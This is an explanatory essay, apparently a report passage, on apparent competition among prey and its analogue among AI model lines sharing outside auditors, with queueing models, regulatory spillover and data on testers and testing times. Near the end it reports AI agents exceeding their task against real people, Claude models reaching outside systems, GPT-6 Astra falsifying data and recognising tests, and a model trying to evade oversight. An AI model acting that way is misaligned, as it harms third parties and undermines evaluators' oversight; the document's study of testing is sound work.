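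Switching has more influence on which prey species survive than on whether they harm or help each other in the long run. If predators leave a species alone when it is rare enough, they cannot eliminate it, and the P* rule no longer applies. But the other prey species can still reduce its density. In Holt's model, the attack rate on each species rises in proportion to that species' density. Adding an identical second species still lowers the first's density by 29%, compared with 50% when attack rates are constant. For switching to produce lasting apparent mutualism, something must again stop predators from multiplying.

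In the short run, the benefit to rarer prey can help conservation. Holt and Bonsall mention the Gir sanctuary in India, where livestock draw lion attacks away from wild hoofed animals that conservationists want to protect. They also warn that switching isn't always stabilising, because in some models where populations already fluctuate, it can worsen the swings and drive prey extinct.

### Moving from one place to another

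The predators discussed so far stay in one place. Mobile predators can gather where prey are plentiful, and they can do this much faster than they can breed. Veech (2001) notes that gathering and changes in how much each predator catches can both happen within minutes or hours.

If the total number of predators is fixed, those that gather in one place must have left another. A boom in species 2 in one wood may therefore protect species 1 in the next. Over the whole landscape the two species help each other, even though no predator has switched or eaten its fill.

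The result can be the opposite inside the wood where the predators gather. Holt and Kotler (1987), in *Short-term apparent competition*, considered prey in one patch surrounded by many similar patches. A predator does best to leave a patch when its catch rate there falls to what it could expect elsewhere, allowing for the journey. Ecologists call this rule the marginal value theorem. Suppose predators leave when their catch rate falls to 1.0 per unit of time. In the disc equation example, this happens when 20 prey remain. If the patch held only species 1, all 20 belong to that species. If it held both, the 20 survivors are divided between them, so each species is scarcer than it would have been alone.

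The argument is the same as for apparent competition at equilibrium, except that predators leave instead of starving. No predator has to be born or die, so the harm can appear within a single season. Holt and Bonsall note that prey in the patch may briefly protect each other before the predators arrive, so an experiment could find either harm or protection depending on when the ecologist counts.

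The result needs predators that choose prey efficiently, still eat both kinds when they leave, and do not interfere with each other. Holt and Kotler also worked out what happens when predators are less capable:

- If predators leave at the right time but can't tell good prey from poor, the good prey attract predators to the patch and so harm the poor prey. The poor prey lower the value of the patch, so predators leave sooner, which helps the good prey.
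- If predators come and go without regard to how much prey there is, the two species can protect each other, because only the time-budget effect remains.

Holt (1987), in *Prey communities in patchy environments*, similarly concluded that when predators gather in rich patches, prey living together there should harm each other in many circumstances, though there are exceptions. He added that prey may also compete directly for hiding places if there are too few.

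### When numbers never settle

Handling time can also lead to apparent mutualism by making populations cycle. In the food-limited example, species 1 and an identical newcomer were expected to settle at 10 each, but with a carrying capacity of 50 they don't. Species 1 and the predators reach a steady state without the newcomer, but adding it destabilizes that state, and all three populations rise and fall indefinitely.

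This matters because a predator gains less when prey is abundant than it loses when prey is scarce. When the two prey species together number 20, each predator catches 1.0 per unit of time, which is what it needs. Suppose, for simplicity, that total prey is 5 half the time and 80 the other half. Each predator then catches 0.4 when prey is scarce and 1.6 when it is abundant, which still averages 1.0. But the average number of prey is now 42.5, more than double. Each of the two prey species averages about 21, slightly more than the 20 that species 1 had when it was alone with the predator. A real cycle would be smoother, but the same principle applies.

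Abrams, Holt and Roth (1998), in *Apparent competition or apparent mutualism?*, explored such cycles in simple mathematical models. They found that removing one prey species often lowered the average density of the other, the reverse of what apparent competition predicts. Where the prey did harm each other, cycles usually reduced the harm. As in the example, this happened because each additional prey animal adds less to the predator's growth rate as prey become more common. Saturation in either the predator's feeding or its breeding can cause this. If one prey species is much easier to catch than the other, then in the model one can also benefit from the other's presence while harming it.

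These results concern cycles that predators and prey generate themselves. Brassil (2006) distinguished these cycles from fluctuations caused by the environment, such as a run of bad winters, and said ecologists understood little about how environmental fluctuations affect the interaction. The results therefore don't justify expecting apparent mutualism wherever populations are unstable.

### Evidence from oaks, greenhouses and cicadas

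Theory describes many ways apparent mutualism can arise, but there is much less field evidence for it than for apparent competition. In one of the clearest tests, Tack and colleagues (2011, *Can we predict indirect interactions from quantitative food webs?*) studied three common species of leaf miner on oak trees. The three species share at least four species of parasitoid. Two of them are closely related and share most of their parasitoids, while the third mostly has its own.

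The ecologists predicted from this that the two relatives would strongly affect each other. They added leaf miners to individual trees, measured the results within a generation and between years, and checked whether they matched natural fluctuations on other trees. The species that shared more parasitoids did affect each other from one year to the next, but the effect was positive, with more of one followed by more of the other. The third species behaved as predicted, with more parasitism on trees where it had been abundant the generation before.

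This is good evidence that knowing who eats whom isn't enough to predict the sign of the effect. It fits less well with the simple account in which prey help each other at first and harm each other later. Handling time should have produced a benefit straight away, but Tack and colleagues found no effect within a generation. The benefit must have come by some slower route, which the experiment doesn't identify.

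The evidence from greenhouses gives a clearer mechanism. Van Maanen and colleagues (*Prey temporarily escape from predation in the presence of a second prey species*, 2012) released two crop pests, western flower thrips and greenhouse whitefly, on the same plant as a predatory mite that eats both. They then followed the spread of all three species along rows of plants. Thrips move more readily than whiteflies, so the researchers expected them to escape if the mites had a reason to stay behind.

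The mites spread more slowly when whiteflies gave them extra food, and the thrips escaped them for a while. Thrips spoiled a higher proportion of the fruit when whiteflies were present. This temporary protection came from the mites' movements, and it could happen even if the mites didn't change how they attacked thrips on any one plant.

The long-term effect may still matter more to a grower. Messelink, van Maanen and colleagues (2008), in *Biological control of thrips and whiteflies by a shared predator*, had studied the same mite and the same two pests and concluded that "two pests are better than one". They wanted apparent competition because it reduces pest numbers, and pointed out that it works on a different time scale from apparent mutualism. A grower who needs undamaged fruit this month could reasonably judge the same whiteflies differently from one who wants fewer pests by the end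 of the season.

Periodical cicadas provide a dramatic example. These insects spend 13 or 17 years underground in eastern North America, then emerge together in enormous numbers. Birds that normally eat caterpillars suddenly have a plentiful, easily caught alternative. *Periodical cicadas disrupt trophic dynamics via community-level shifts in Avian Foraging* (Getman-Pickering and colleagues, 2023) measured how this affected caterpillars during the 2021 emergence in Maryland.

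The researchers and local birdwatchers recorded 82 bird species eating cicadas, from tiny gnatcatchers to trumpeter swans. At the main study site, 52% of 229 feeding observations involved cicadas. To measure the danger to caterpillars, the team glued 80 plasticine caterpillars to young oaks each week and looked for beak marks. Because the number of models stayed the same, changes in the strike rate reflected how birds were hunting, not how many caterpillars there were.

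Before the cicadas emerged, birds pecked about 30% of the model caterpillars each week. That share fell below 10% during the emergence and recovered by early August. A second site about 100 kilometres away showed the same dip. Real caterpillars and other leaf-eating insects on the oaks were more than twice as dense in late June as in the two following summers, although the numbers in May had been similar in all three years. Leaf damage was also roughly double that of the years before and after.

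Each link in the explanation therefore has its own evidence. The main weakness is that the researchers studied only one emergence, with no comparable cicada-free site that summer and, because of Covid restrictions, no insect counts from the year before. But the timing of the drop in bird strikes makes another explanation hard to defend. Weiss (2025), in *Cicada emergence alters forest food webs*, adds that strikes on the model caterpillars returned to their high pre-emergence level the following year. There was no sign that the extra food had produced enough additional birds to put caterpillars at greater risk than before, as the cicadas had gone too quickly to have that effect.

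The data do not show how much of the protection came from birds being full and how much from birds looking for cicadas instead, because either would produce the same drop in beak marks. The caterpillars also benefited far more than they could have helped billions of cicadas, so this apparent mutualism is very one-sided.

### Caribou, moose and deer

Woodland caribou in western Canada show how the same relationship can look different over two time scales. Logging has given moose and deer better food, and milder winters have helped them survive. More moose and deer support more wolves and cougars, which also kill caribou. This is a well-documented case of apparent competition, and an obvious remedy is to reduce the number of moose and deer.

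In *Using Predator-Prey Theory to Predict Outcomes of Broadscale Experiments*, Serrouya, Wittmann and colleagues (2015) modeled what happens to caribou while predators are still numerous. They applied the two-prey disc equation to cougars hunting deer and caribou, with a handling time of about 13 days per kill, since a cougar eats around 30 deer a year. In their model, cougar numbers lag behind changes in prey.

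In the model, suddenly removing 82% of the deer made caribou numbers fall by 18% when cougars took two years to respond. Spreading the same cut over 20 years reduced the loss to 7%. The loss was larger if deer were initially more abundant or if cougars took longer to decline. Killing some predators at the same time reduced the loss. In thousands of runs that varied all the uncertain values together, caribou never increased immediately after a sudden cut.

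They then compared the model with two events in the Columbia Mountains of British Columbia. In 1997 extremely deep snow made the deer population crash, and hunters' success rate dropped by 78% the next autumn. Cougars began to decline only one or two years later. Caribou numbers had been roughly stable but fell by about 40% between 1997 and 2002. The model had predicted a decline of about 17%.

Radio collars provide some direct evidence that cougars were responsible. Before the crash, cougars killed one collared caribou in 129 caribou-years of tracking (one animal followed for a year is one caribou-year). In the two years after it, they killed three in 65. The rate rose about sixfold, but this estimate is based on only four deaths. Deep snow could also have harmed caribou in other ways, which may partly explain why the decline was so much larger than predicted.

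The other event was an experiment on moose. In 2003 the authorities in one area issued ten times as many moose-hunting permits, while a reference area kept its usual policy. *Experimental moose reduction lowers wolf density and stops decline of endangered caribou* (Serrouya and colleagues, 2017) reports that moose in the first area fell by 70% and that wolves declined too. Annual survival of adult caribou rose there from 78% to 88%, but fell in the reference area. The largest caribou herd, of about 150 animals, stopped declining.

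The success was limited. Two herds of fewer than 50 caribou kept shrinking, the number of young joining the herds did not rise, and even the largest herd did not recover. Still, wolves did not switch to hunting caribou the way cougars apparently had. One reason may be that wolves dispersed at 2.5 times the rate seen in the reference area, so their numbers could fall without many of them starving.

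The two events agree with the model, although they don't cleanly compare fast and slow cuts because they involved different predators and different main prey. Abundant deer harm caribou in the long run by supporting cougars, but while cougar numbers stay high, the deer also draw their hunting away from caribou. If the deer are removed quickly, caribou lose this protection before cougar numbers fall. A conservationist who counted caribou two years after a sudden cut might therefore conclude that deer had been good for them, while one who compared places with many and few deer might conclude the opposite, and both could be right about the period they had studied.

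### Which conditions produce which sign

In this table, a plus means an increase in one prey species benefits the other, and a minus means it harms the other. Two signs give the effect in each direction.

| What the predators do | When or where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spend time handling each capture, with their numbers not yet changed | Short run | +, + |
| Switch to the commoner prey, with their numbers not yet changed | Short run | + for the rarer prey |
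| Increase until food limits them, and numbers settle | Long run | −, − |
| Stay at a fixed number, with no handling time or switching | Any time | 0, 0 |
| Stay at a fixed number, and saturate or switch | Long run | +, + |
| Interfere with each other, with no handling time or switching | Long run | Weaker −, − |
| Gather where prey are plentiful and leave when the catch drops | Same patch | −, − |
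| Gather where prey are plentiful, with total numbers fixed | Between patches | +, + |
| Come and go regardless of how much prey there is | Same patch | +, + possible |
| Leave at the right time but fail to reject poor prey | Same patch | + for good prey, − for poor prey |
| Saturate, and cycle with their prey | Long-run average | Weaker −, − or sometimes +, + |

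## Which of these effects should two model lines with one auditing team show?

The answer depends on what counts as the prey. If failures are the prey, a team of fixed size should produce apparent mutualism, in which each line's presence reduces the number of failures found in the other. If audit hours are a food that both lines need, the result is ordinary competition. If the model lines are the prey and legal restrictions are the predator, trouble in one line can bring restrictions on the other, which is apparent competition. More than one of these effects can happen at once, and they need different remedies.

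### Failures as the prey

For a team of fixed size, the disc equation carries over with new names. Let F₁ be the number of latent failures in developer A's line and F₂ the number in developer B's. The attack rate a becomes the chance that an hour of searching exposes any particular failure, and h is the time it takes to confirm and report one. An auditor who works 40 hours a week, and whose searches cover both lines at once, should find this many failures in A's line each week:

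40 × aF₁/(1 + ahF₁ + ahF₂)

The values a = 0.002, h = 20 hours and F₁ = 20 are invented to show the mechanism. Any particular failure would take 500 hours of searching to find on average, but with 20 failures in A's line, an auditor finds one every 25 hours of searching. Confirming and reporting it takes another 20 hours. An auditor who tests only A therefore finds one failure every 45 hours, or 0.89 a week.

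If B's line also has 20 failures, the same searches expose twice as many. The auditor then spends more of the week confirming failures, and the number found in A's line falls to 0.62 a week. If B's line has 60 failures, that number falls to 0.38, although the auditor finds more in total, about 1.5 a week.

More staff can cancel the effect. To keep finding 0.89 failures a week in A's line, the auditor would need 58 hours a week instead of 40 if B's line has 20 failures, and 93 if it has 60. A team of six would have to grow in the same proportion, to about nine people in the first case and 14 in the second. If the team grows beyond the break-even point, it finds A's failures faster than it did before B arrived. For example, with 60 failures in B's line and 120 hours a week, the team finds 1.14 a week in A's. This is apparent competition among failures, and it depends on extra auditors just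 as the ecological version depends on extra predators.

All of this assumes that one search covers both lines. A predator walking through a wood can come across either species, but a tester usually has to choose which model to question. The table shows finds per week in A's line, which has 20 latent failures throughout, under three ways of working:

| How the auditor works | A only | B added, with no failures | B added, with 20 failures | B added, with 60 failures |
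|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search covers both lines | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Equal search time for each line, with all reports coming out of the same week | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Half the week reserved for each line | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The change in the number of failures found in A between "A only" and a flawless B is the effect of B's presence, and any further drop is the effect of B's failures. When one search covers both lines, B's presence has no effect, but 60 failures in B reduce the number found in A by 57%. When each line has its own half of the week, adding B halves the number found in A, regardless of how many failures B has. The middle arrangement has both effects.

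The top row roughly describes an automated test suite that sends the same requests to both models and leaves people only to confirm the failures. Work that needs close attention to one model, such as a long attempt to talk it out of its safeguards or a study of its internal workings, fits the other two rows better. Adding a second line will therefore usually reduce the number of failures found in the first, even if the second has none. Whether failures in the second line reduce that number further depends on whether the auditors can take time from one line to write up the other.

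Faster tools can strengthen the effect, weaken it or leave it unchanged, because its strength depends on a multiplied by h. Suppose new software makes searching ten times as fast and leaves confirmation at 20 hours. When one search covers both lines, finds in A's line rise to 1.78 a week with no B and to 0.48 when B's line has 60 failures, but B's line now reduces finds in A's line by 73% instead of 57%. Cutting confirmation from 20 hours to two at the original search speed would lower that loss to 18%. If searching and confirmation both became ten times as fast, finds would rise tenfold and the loss would stay at 57%.

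False alarms in B's line also take auditing time away from A's. An auditor may need many hours to establish that a suspicious answer from B's model was caused by a fault in the test. The number of confirmed failures in B's line can therefore understate its effect on A's.

### What changes because failures do not breed

Holt's predators reach a balance with their prey because the surviving prey keep breeding. A model's failures don't multiply this way. If the team records each failure it finds and no new ones appear, fewer remain to be found, and B's failures protect A's less and less.

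Even a temporary delay in finding failures matters when there is a deadline. Suppose both models launch in eight weeks and one search covers both. By launch, the auditor finds 32% of the 20 failures in A's line if A is the only client, 23% if B's line also starts with 20 failures, and 15% if B's line starts with 60.

Without a deadline, sharing the auditor delays the discovery of A's failures but does not prevent it. Finding 90% of them takes about 38 weeks without B, 47 weeks if B's line starts with 20 failures and 65 weeks if it starts with 60. In the last case, the auditor also finds 54 failures in B's line at 20 hours each, which accounts for all 27 extra weeks.

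New releases and updates do bring new failures, which is the nearest equivalent to breeding. If A's line gains one every two weeks, then in the long run the auditor must find one every two weeks, or the number of latent failures would go on rising. This is true with or without B, as long as the auditor can keep up. B's line changes how many failures are waiting and how long they wait:

| New failures in B's line per week | Found in A's line per week, in the long run | Latent in A's line | Average time before discovery |
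|---|---|---|---|
| No B | 0.5 | 8 | 17 weeks |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 weeks |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 42 | 83 weeks |

Someone who tracked only the number of failures found each week in A's line would see no lasting change, even though failures were staying hidden five times as long. A developer that replaced its models every few months would retire many of them before the auditor found their failures. The auditor can handle at most two failures a week (40 hours at 20 hours each), so the backlog grows without limit if the two lines together gain more than that.

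*Maintenance and Testing Effort Modelled by Linear and Non Linear Dynamic Systems* (Tonella, 2001) models software defects as prey and programmers' effort to remove them as the predator. As the number of remaining defects falls, effort first rises and then declines, much as predator numbers do when prey become scarce. Data from two software projects supported the approach. Effort responds to the supply of defects, which is something like a numerical response. The model therefore supports the comparison between testing and predation, but it can't show whether indirect coupling occurs because it has no second program drawing on the same programmers.

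### Audit hours as a shared resource

When the auditor reserves half the week for each line, they find half as many failures in A's line, even if B's has none. This loss is ordinary resource competition rather than shared predation, because the two lines need the same scarce hours, like two hares eating the same winter food.

Holt deliberately left direct competition between prey out of his 1977 models so that he could study the predator's effect separately. In all of them, each prey species lives on its own resources and would not compete with the other if the predator were absent. He reported that adding direct competition would not change his conclusions in any essential way. His broad definition of apparent competition would also cover competition for audit hours, but he used plain "competition" for species that share a scarce resource.

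The two causes have different remedies. If B's failures take auditing time from A, then A gains when B builds a better model or when someone finds a quicker way to confirm faults. If B's mere presence takes that time, the quality of B's model makes no difference, and only more staff or a different division of the week will help A.

Unlike most food, audit hours can't be stored, so an hour the team doesn't use this week won't help if two models arrive at once next week. The two lines therefore compete over when they get hours as well as how many they get. A team with plenty of spare hours over the year can still be busy when A needs it.

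Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Imagine a team that audits one model at a time, in order of arrival. Models arrive at random, and audits vary widely in length (technically, they follow an exponential distribution) but average two weeks. The load, ρ, is the share of the time that the team is busy, and s is the average length of an audit. Jain (2015), in *Analysis of A Single Queue*, gives the standard results for such a queue:

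average wait = ρs/(1 − ρ)

chance of waiting longer than t = ρe^(−(1 − ρ)t/s)

If A sends a model every five weeks on average, the load is 40%. A model then waits 1.3 weeks on average before its audit starts, and has a 12% chance of waiting more than four weeks. If B starts sending models at the same rate, the load doubles to 80%. The average wait rises sixfold to eight weeks, although A sends no more models than before, and the chance of waiting more than four weeks rises to 54%. If A always submits its models four weeks before launch, more than half will launch before their audits start.

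The formula has 1 − ρ in the denominator, so each extra bit of load lengthens the wait more than the last. B's failures can therefore add to the wait beyond what B's presence alone adds. If B's models are so flawed that their audits average three weeks instead of two, the load reaches 100% and the queue never stops growing.

Sharing auditors does no harm if the second client adds enough capacity. Suppose B pays for a second team like the first, and both teams take models from a single list. By Jain's formula for several servers, the average wait is then 0.4 weeks, compared with 1.3 weeks for A's models when A had a team to itself, because a model waits only when both teams are busy. A developer with dedicated auditors may therefore wait longer than one that shares a larger pool.

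The exact figures depend on models arriving at random and audits varying randomly in length. If models arrived at regular intervals and every audit took exactly two weeks, nobody would wait even at 80% load. Developers can book ahead, which should shorten the waits, but rivals who rush to launch in the same month would make them longer.

The effect of a long wait also depends on what the developer does. If the developer postpones the launch until the audit is complete, it loses time and money by sharing auditors, but the auditors need not miss more failures. If it launches on the planned date after a shorter audit or none, the share of failures found by launch goes down.

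### Restrictions as the predator

The model lines themselves can also be treated as the prey. A line is then "abundant" when many people can use it, and the predator is whatever restricts that use, such as a ban, an approval requirement or an order to withdraw a model. If failures in A's line lead the authorities to enforce stricter rules on everyone, those rules restrict the use of B's line too. If failures in B's line restrict the use of A's in the same way, the harm is mutual, which makes this true apparent competition.

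The predator in this version does not have to breed or eat. Holt and Bonsall compare generalist predators with pesticides, which farmers apply more heavily as pests multiply, harming harmless species nearby. They also describe how a harmful microbe can provoke a broad immune response that eliminates harmless microbes. An industry-wide rule could have a similar effect on developers who had nothing to do with the original problem.

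The European Union's ban on "nudification" tools is a plausible example. *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules* (Vaid, 2026) reports that the EU was responding partly to incidents earlier in the year, when people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to create and spread millions of sexually explicit images of women and children. The ban covers all providers, not just Grok's. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on its final vote, they may not put a system on the EU market that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has adequate safeguards against this. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

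So misuse of one product contributed to a restriction on unrelated ones. The restriction harms some providers more than others, much as prey species differ in how many predators they can withstand. A provider whose safeguards already work loses little, while one with weak safeguards must improve them or leave the market. Because the same law postponed duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, it would be wrong to say that Grok's failures made European regulation stricter overall.

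An American case from June 2026 looks even more like apparent competition, but the evidence for it is weaker. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request.

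Did Anthropic's trouble cause OpenAI's? The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every leading developer, and that OpenAI certainly took note. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the big question since 12 June had been whether the government was singling out Anthropic or starting a policy for the whole industry, and he took the news about OpenAI to mean the latter.

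But the government may have restricted both companies for a common reason. President Trump had ordered a voluntary framework for the most capable models on 2 June, ten days before the controls. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices made their request to OpenAI while the administration was building a system for testing new models. Officials might have asked OpenAI for the same limits even if Anthropic's models had not caused alarm in June. The Center for American Progress itself traces the June order to Mythos's hacking abilities, which Anthropic had announced in April. On that account, one line did affect the other, but because of what Mythos could do rather than a failure that auditors had found in it.

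According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the government's side described the failure as a serious jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, while Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor weaknesses. Lawfare also reports that the government had no plans at that stage to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. That counts against the idea that one failure immediately led to enforcement against everyone, though OpenAI then accepted limits without a formal order.

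The restrictions were also brief. The government lifted Anthropic's on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*) and approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July. The European ban is better evidence that restrictions can spread from one line to others, because it explicitly covers other companies' products and its origin is at least partly clear. Neither case shows harm in both directions.

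Two further differences from the ecological model make the long-run effect hard to predict. A predator that eliminates its prey starves, but a law can remain in force long after the failures that prompted it have stopped, so it may still restrict B's line when A's has been safe for years. Unlike the prey in Holt's model, developers also compete directly with each other, for customers. When the government withdrew Anthropic's models, some of their users presumably switched to OpenAI's, and B can gain more from a rival's absence than it loses to a stricter rule.

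Restrictions on a line and the number of failures found in it can rise together. OpenAI planned to continue testing GPT-5.6 during its limited preview. If a scandal in A's line leads the authorities to demand longer testing of B's, auditors will probably find more of B's failures. The longer testing would hurt B's business, at least at first, but it is one way an auditing team might get the extra hours it needs to pass the break-even point.

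### Auditors do not live on failures

The number of lynx depends on the supply of hares, because a lynx that catches too few dies, but an auditor who finds nothing in a month usually still gets paid. The size of an auditing team depends on contracts, grants and public budgets, which a discovery can increase or reduce. An alarming failure may persuade a developer or a government to pay for more testing, or it may annoy the developer enough to end the contract. A long period without discoveries may look like proof that a model is safe or that its auditors are no good.

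Apparent competition among failures requires that finding more of them leads to more auditing, which depends on people's decisions. The closest match to a predator is a freelance tester who earns a bounty for each flaw and will quit if flaws become too rare, like the trawler crews in Lotka's example. A public team with a fixed annual budget is closer to a predator whose numbers don't depend on its food supply, so failures in each model line could keep taking up auditing time that would otherwise go to the other, as long as the budget stayed the same.

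### Found failures may remain, and both lines may have the same ones

A lynx removes a hare from the population by eating it, but a failure that an auditor finds stays in the model until the developer fixes it. The developer may decide that a fix is too expensive or would make the model less useful, so the number of failures found is a poor measure of how much safer the model has become.

Unfixed failures also keep taking up the team's time. In the detection model, a failure takes no more time once the auditor has reported it. In practice, an automated search may keep producing examples of a known fault, and somebody has to check whether each one shows a new fault. Retesting takes more time, and a fix may have introduced other faults. If B is slow to repair its models, its old failures can take time away from testing A long after they are discovered, and A's findings will be delayed longer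 than the simple calculation implies.

Finally, the equations treat F₁ and F₂ as separate numbers, like the populations of two species. Two developers who train their models in similar ways, or on much of the same text, may give both lines the same flaw. Finding it in B's line gives the auditor a strong hint about where to look in A's, so B's failures can raise the number found in A's instead of lowering it. Because both lines contain the flaw, findings may also rise in both at once, even if separate teams test them and neither line affects the other.

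A shared flaw also complicates the American case. According to Lawfare, Anthropic maintained that the government already knew about the weaknesses in its model and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. If that is right, officials had a reason to be cautious about GPT-5.6 based on OpenAI's own line. A limit on its release would then be a response to failures in OpenAI's models and would not require any effect from Anthropic's.

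## Do AI developers share auditors, and how scarce is the auditors' time?

OpenAI and Anthropic use several of the same outside testers, sometimes within the same month. The testers often have only a few days per model, but much of that time shortage comes from the developers, who decide when to hand over a model and how heavily testers can use it. Such limits do not by themselves make the testing of one company's models affect the testing of another's.

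### Who tests whose models

Two of the main outside testers are government bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The other is a small division of the US Department of Commerce, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026 and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The best-known private testers are METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do without human help, and Apollo Research, a company that looks for models that deceive or sabotage the people they work for.

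Most of the evidence about who tests what comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests when they release it. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, also compared outside testing at eight developers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the length of each test from public documents. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, but most entries quote the original document.

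The table lists models that each tester examined in 2025 and 2026.

| Tester | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 5 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | – |
| METR | GPT-4.5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | – |
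| Apollo Research | GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 (no formal assessment) | – |
| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 | – |
| SecureBio | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | – | – |
| Gray Swan | GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra | – | – |
| FAR.AI and Microsoft's AI Red Team | GPT-5 | – | – |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | – | – | Z.ai |
| Testers that the developer did not name | – | – | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 |

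A dash doesn't prove that no test took place, because developers don't name all their testers. Even so, at least five organisations have worked on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular is one of the five. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight*, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular in 2026 left test systems connected to the internet, and Claude models reached the working systems of three outside organisations.

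One team at the UK institute tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, though companies that hire the same organisation may not get the same people. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 through the same simulated scenarios. The model worked as a research assistant at an AI company, and the testers watched for sabotage of safety research. They could read the Anthropic models' full chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but not GPT-5's.

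It is harder to tell whether other developers belong to the same network. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays outside groups for their time, but didn't name them. The institute found no mention of outside testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it looked at.

A developer can also add to a shared team's work without ever contacting the team, by releasing a strong open-weight model, which anyone can download. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of two such models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models from several months earlier.

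### Budgets and staff

The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). The British budget is therefore roughly $80 million. Assuming one tester costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computing.

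The centre has also been unstable. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next director resigned after a few months, and other staff have left. By August it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and Congress was asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one developer apparently wanted the shared tester to grow.

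The British institute is in a better position. But its budget doesn't show how much testing it can do before launches, because the institute also studies how AI models persuade people, builds testing software that other countries use, and gives grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They also note that it pays less than private companies.

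Between August 2025 and September 2026, the institute tested at least seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, or about one every two months. Even for an organisation of its size, the workload may be heavier than this average suggests, because the tests arrive in bursts, the public record is incomplete, and a single problem can occupy many people for weeks.

One such problem arose in 2026, when AI agents with internet access went beyond their task in a test of hacking ability and took sustained action against real people. The AI Security Institute reported this in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Several of its teams then worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and by 1 October it could resume most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

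In the disc equation's terms, the pause was a very long handling time. It also came at a bad time, because on 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls "Critical". If one company's model causes an incident like this, every other company that relies on the same tester may have to wait, which would be an unusually strong form of indirect coupling.

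### How many days testers get

Under the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, but testers usually get less. For example, outside testers had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only a week (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

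Most of these figures come from miclchen. The last is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Release | Tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | Less than a week |
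| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week to three during 2025 before dropping to two, and the later rows mostly involve other testers, so these figures don't show a steady decline. Some developers report longer periods. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that one outside tester had between three and five weeks, and xAI reported more than five.

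Some testers told Axios in July 2026, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testing organisations often had to share one connection to the model, which capped how fast they could send questions. They quickly reached the cap and couldn't run large tests before the launch.

Charnock and colleagues explain that testers given three weeks or less can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. It did report results for GPT-6 Astra, including that the model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task. But Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested. Because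 of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

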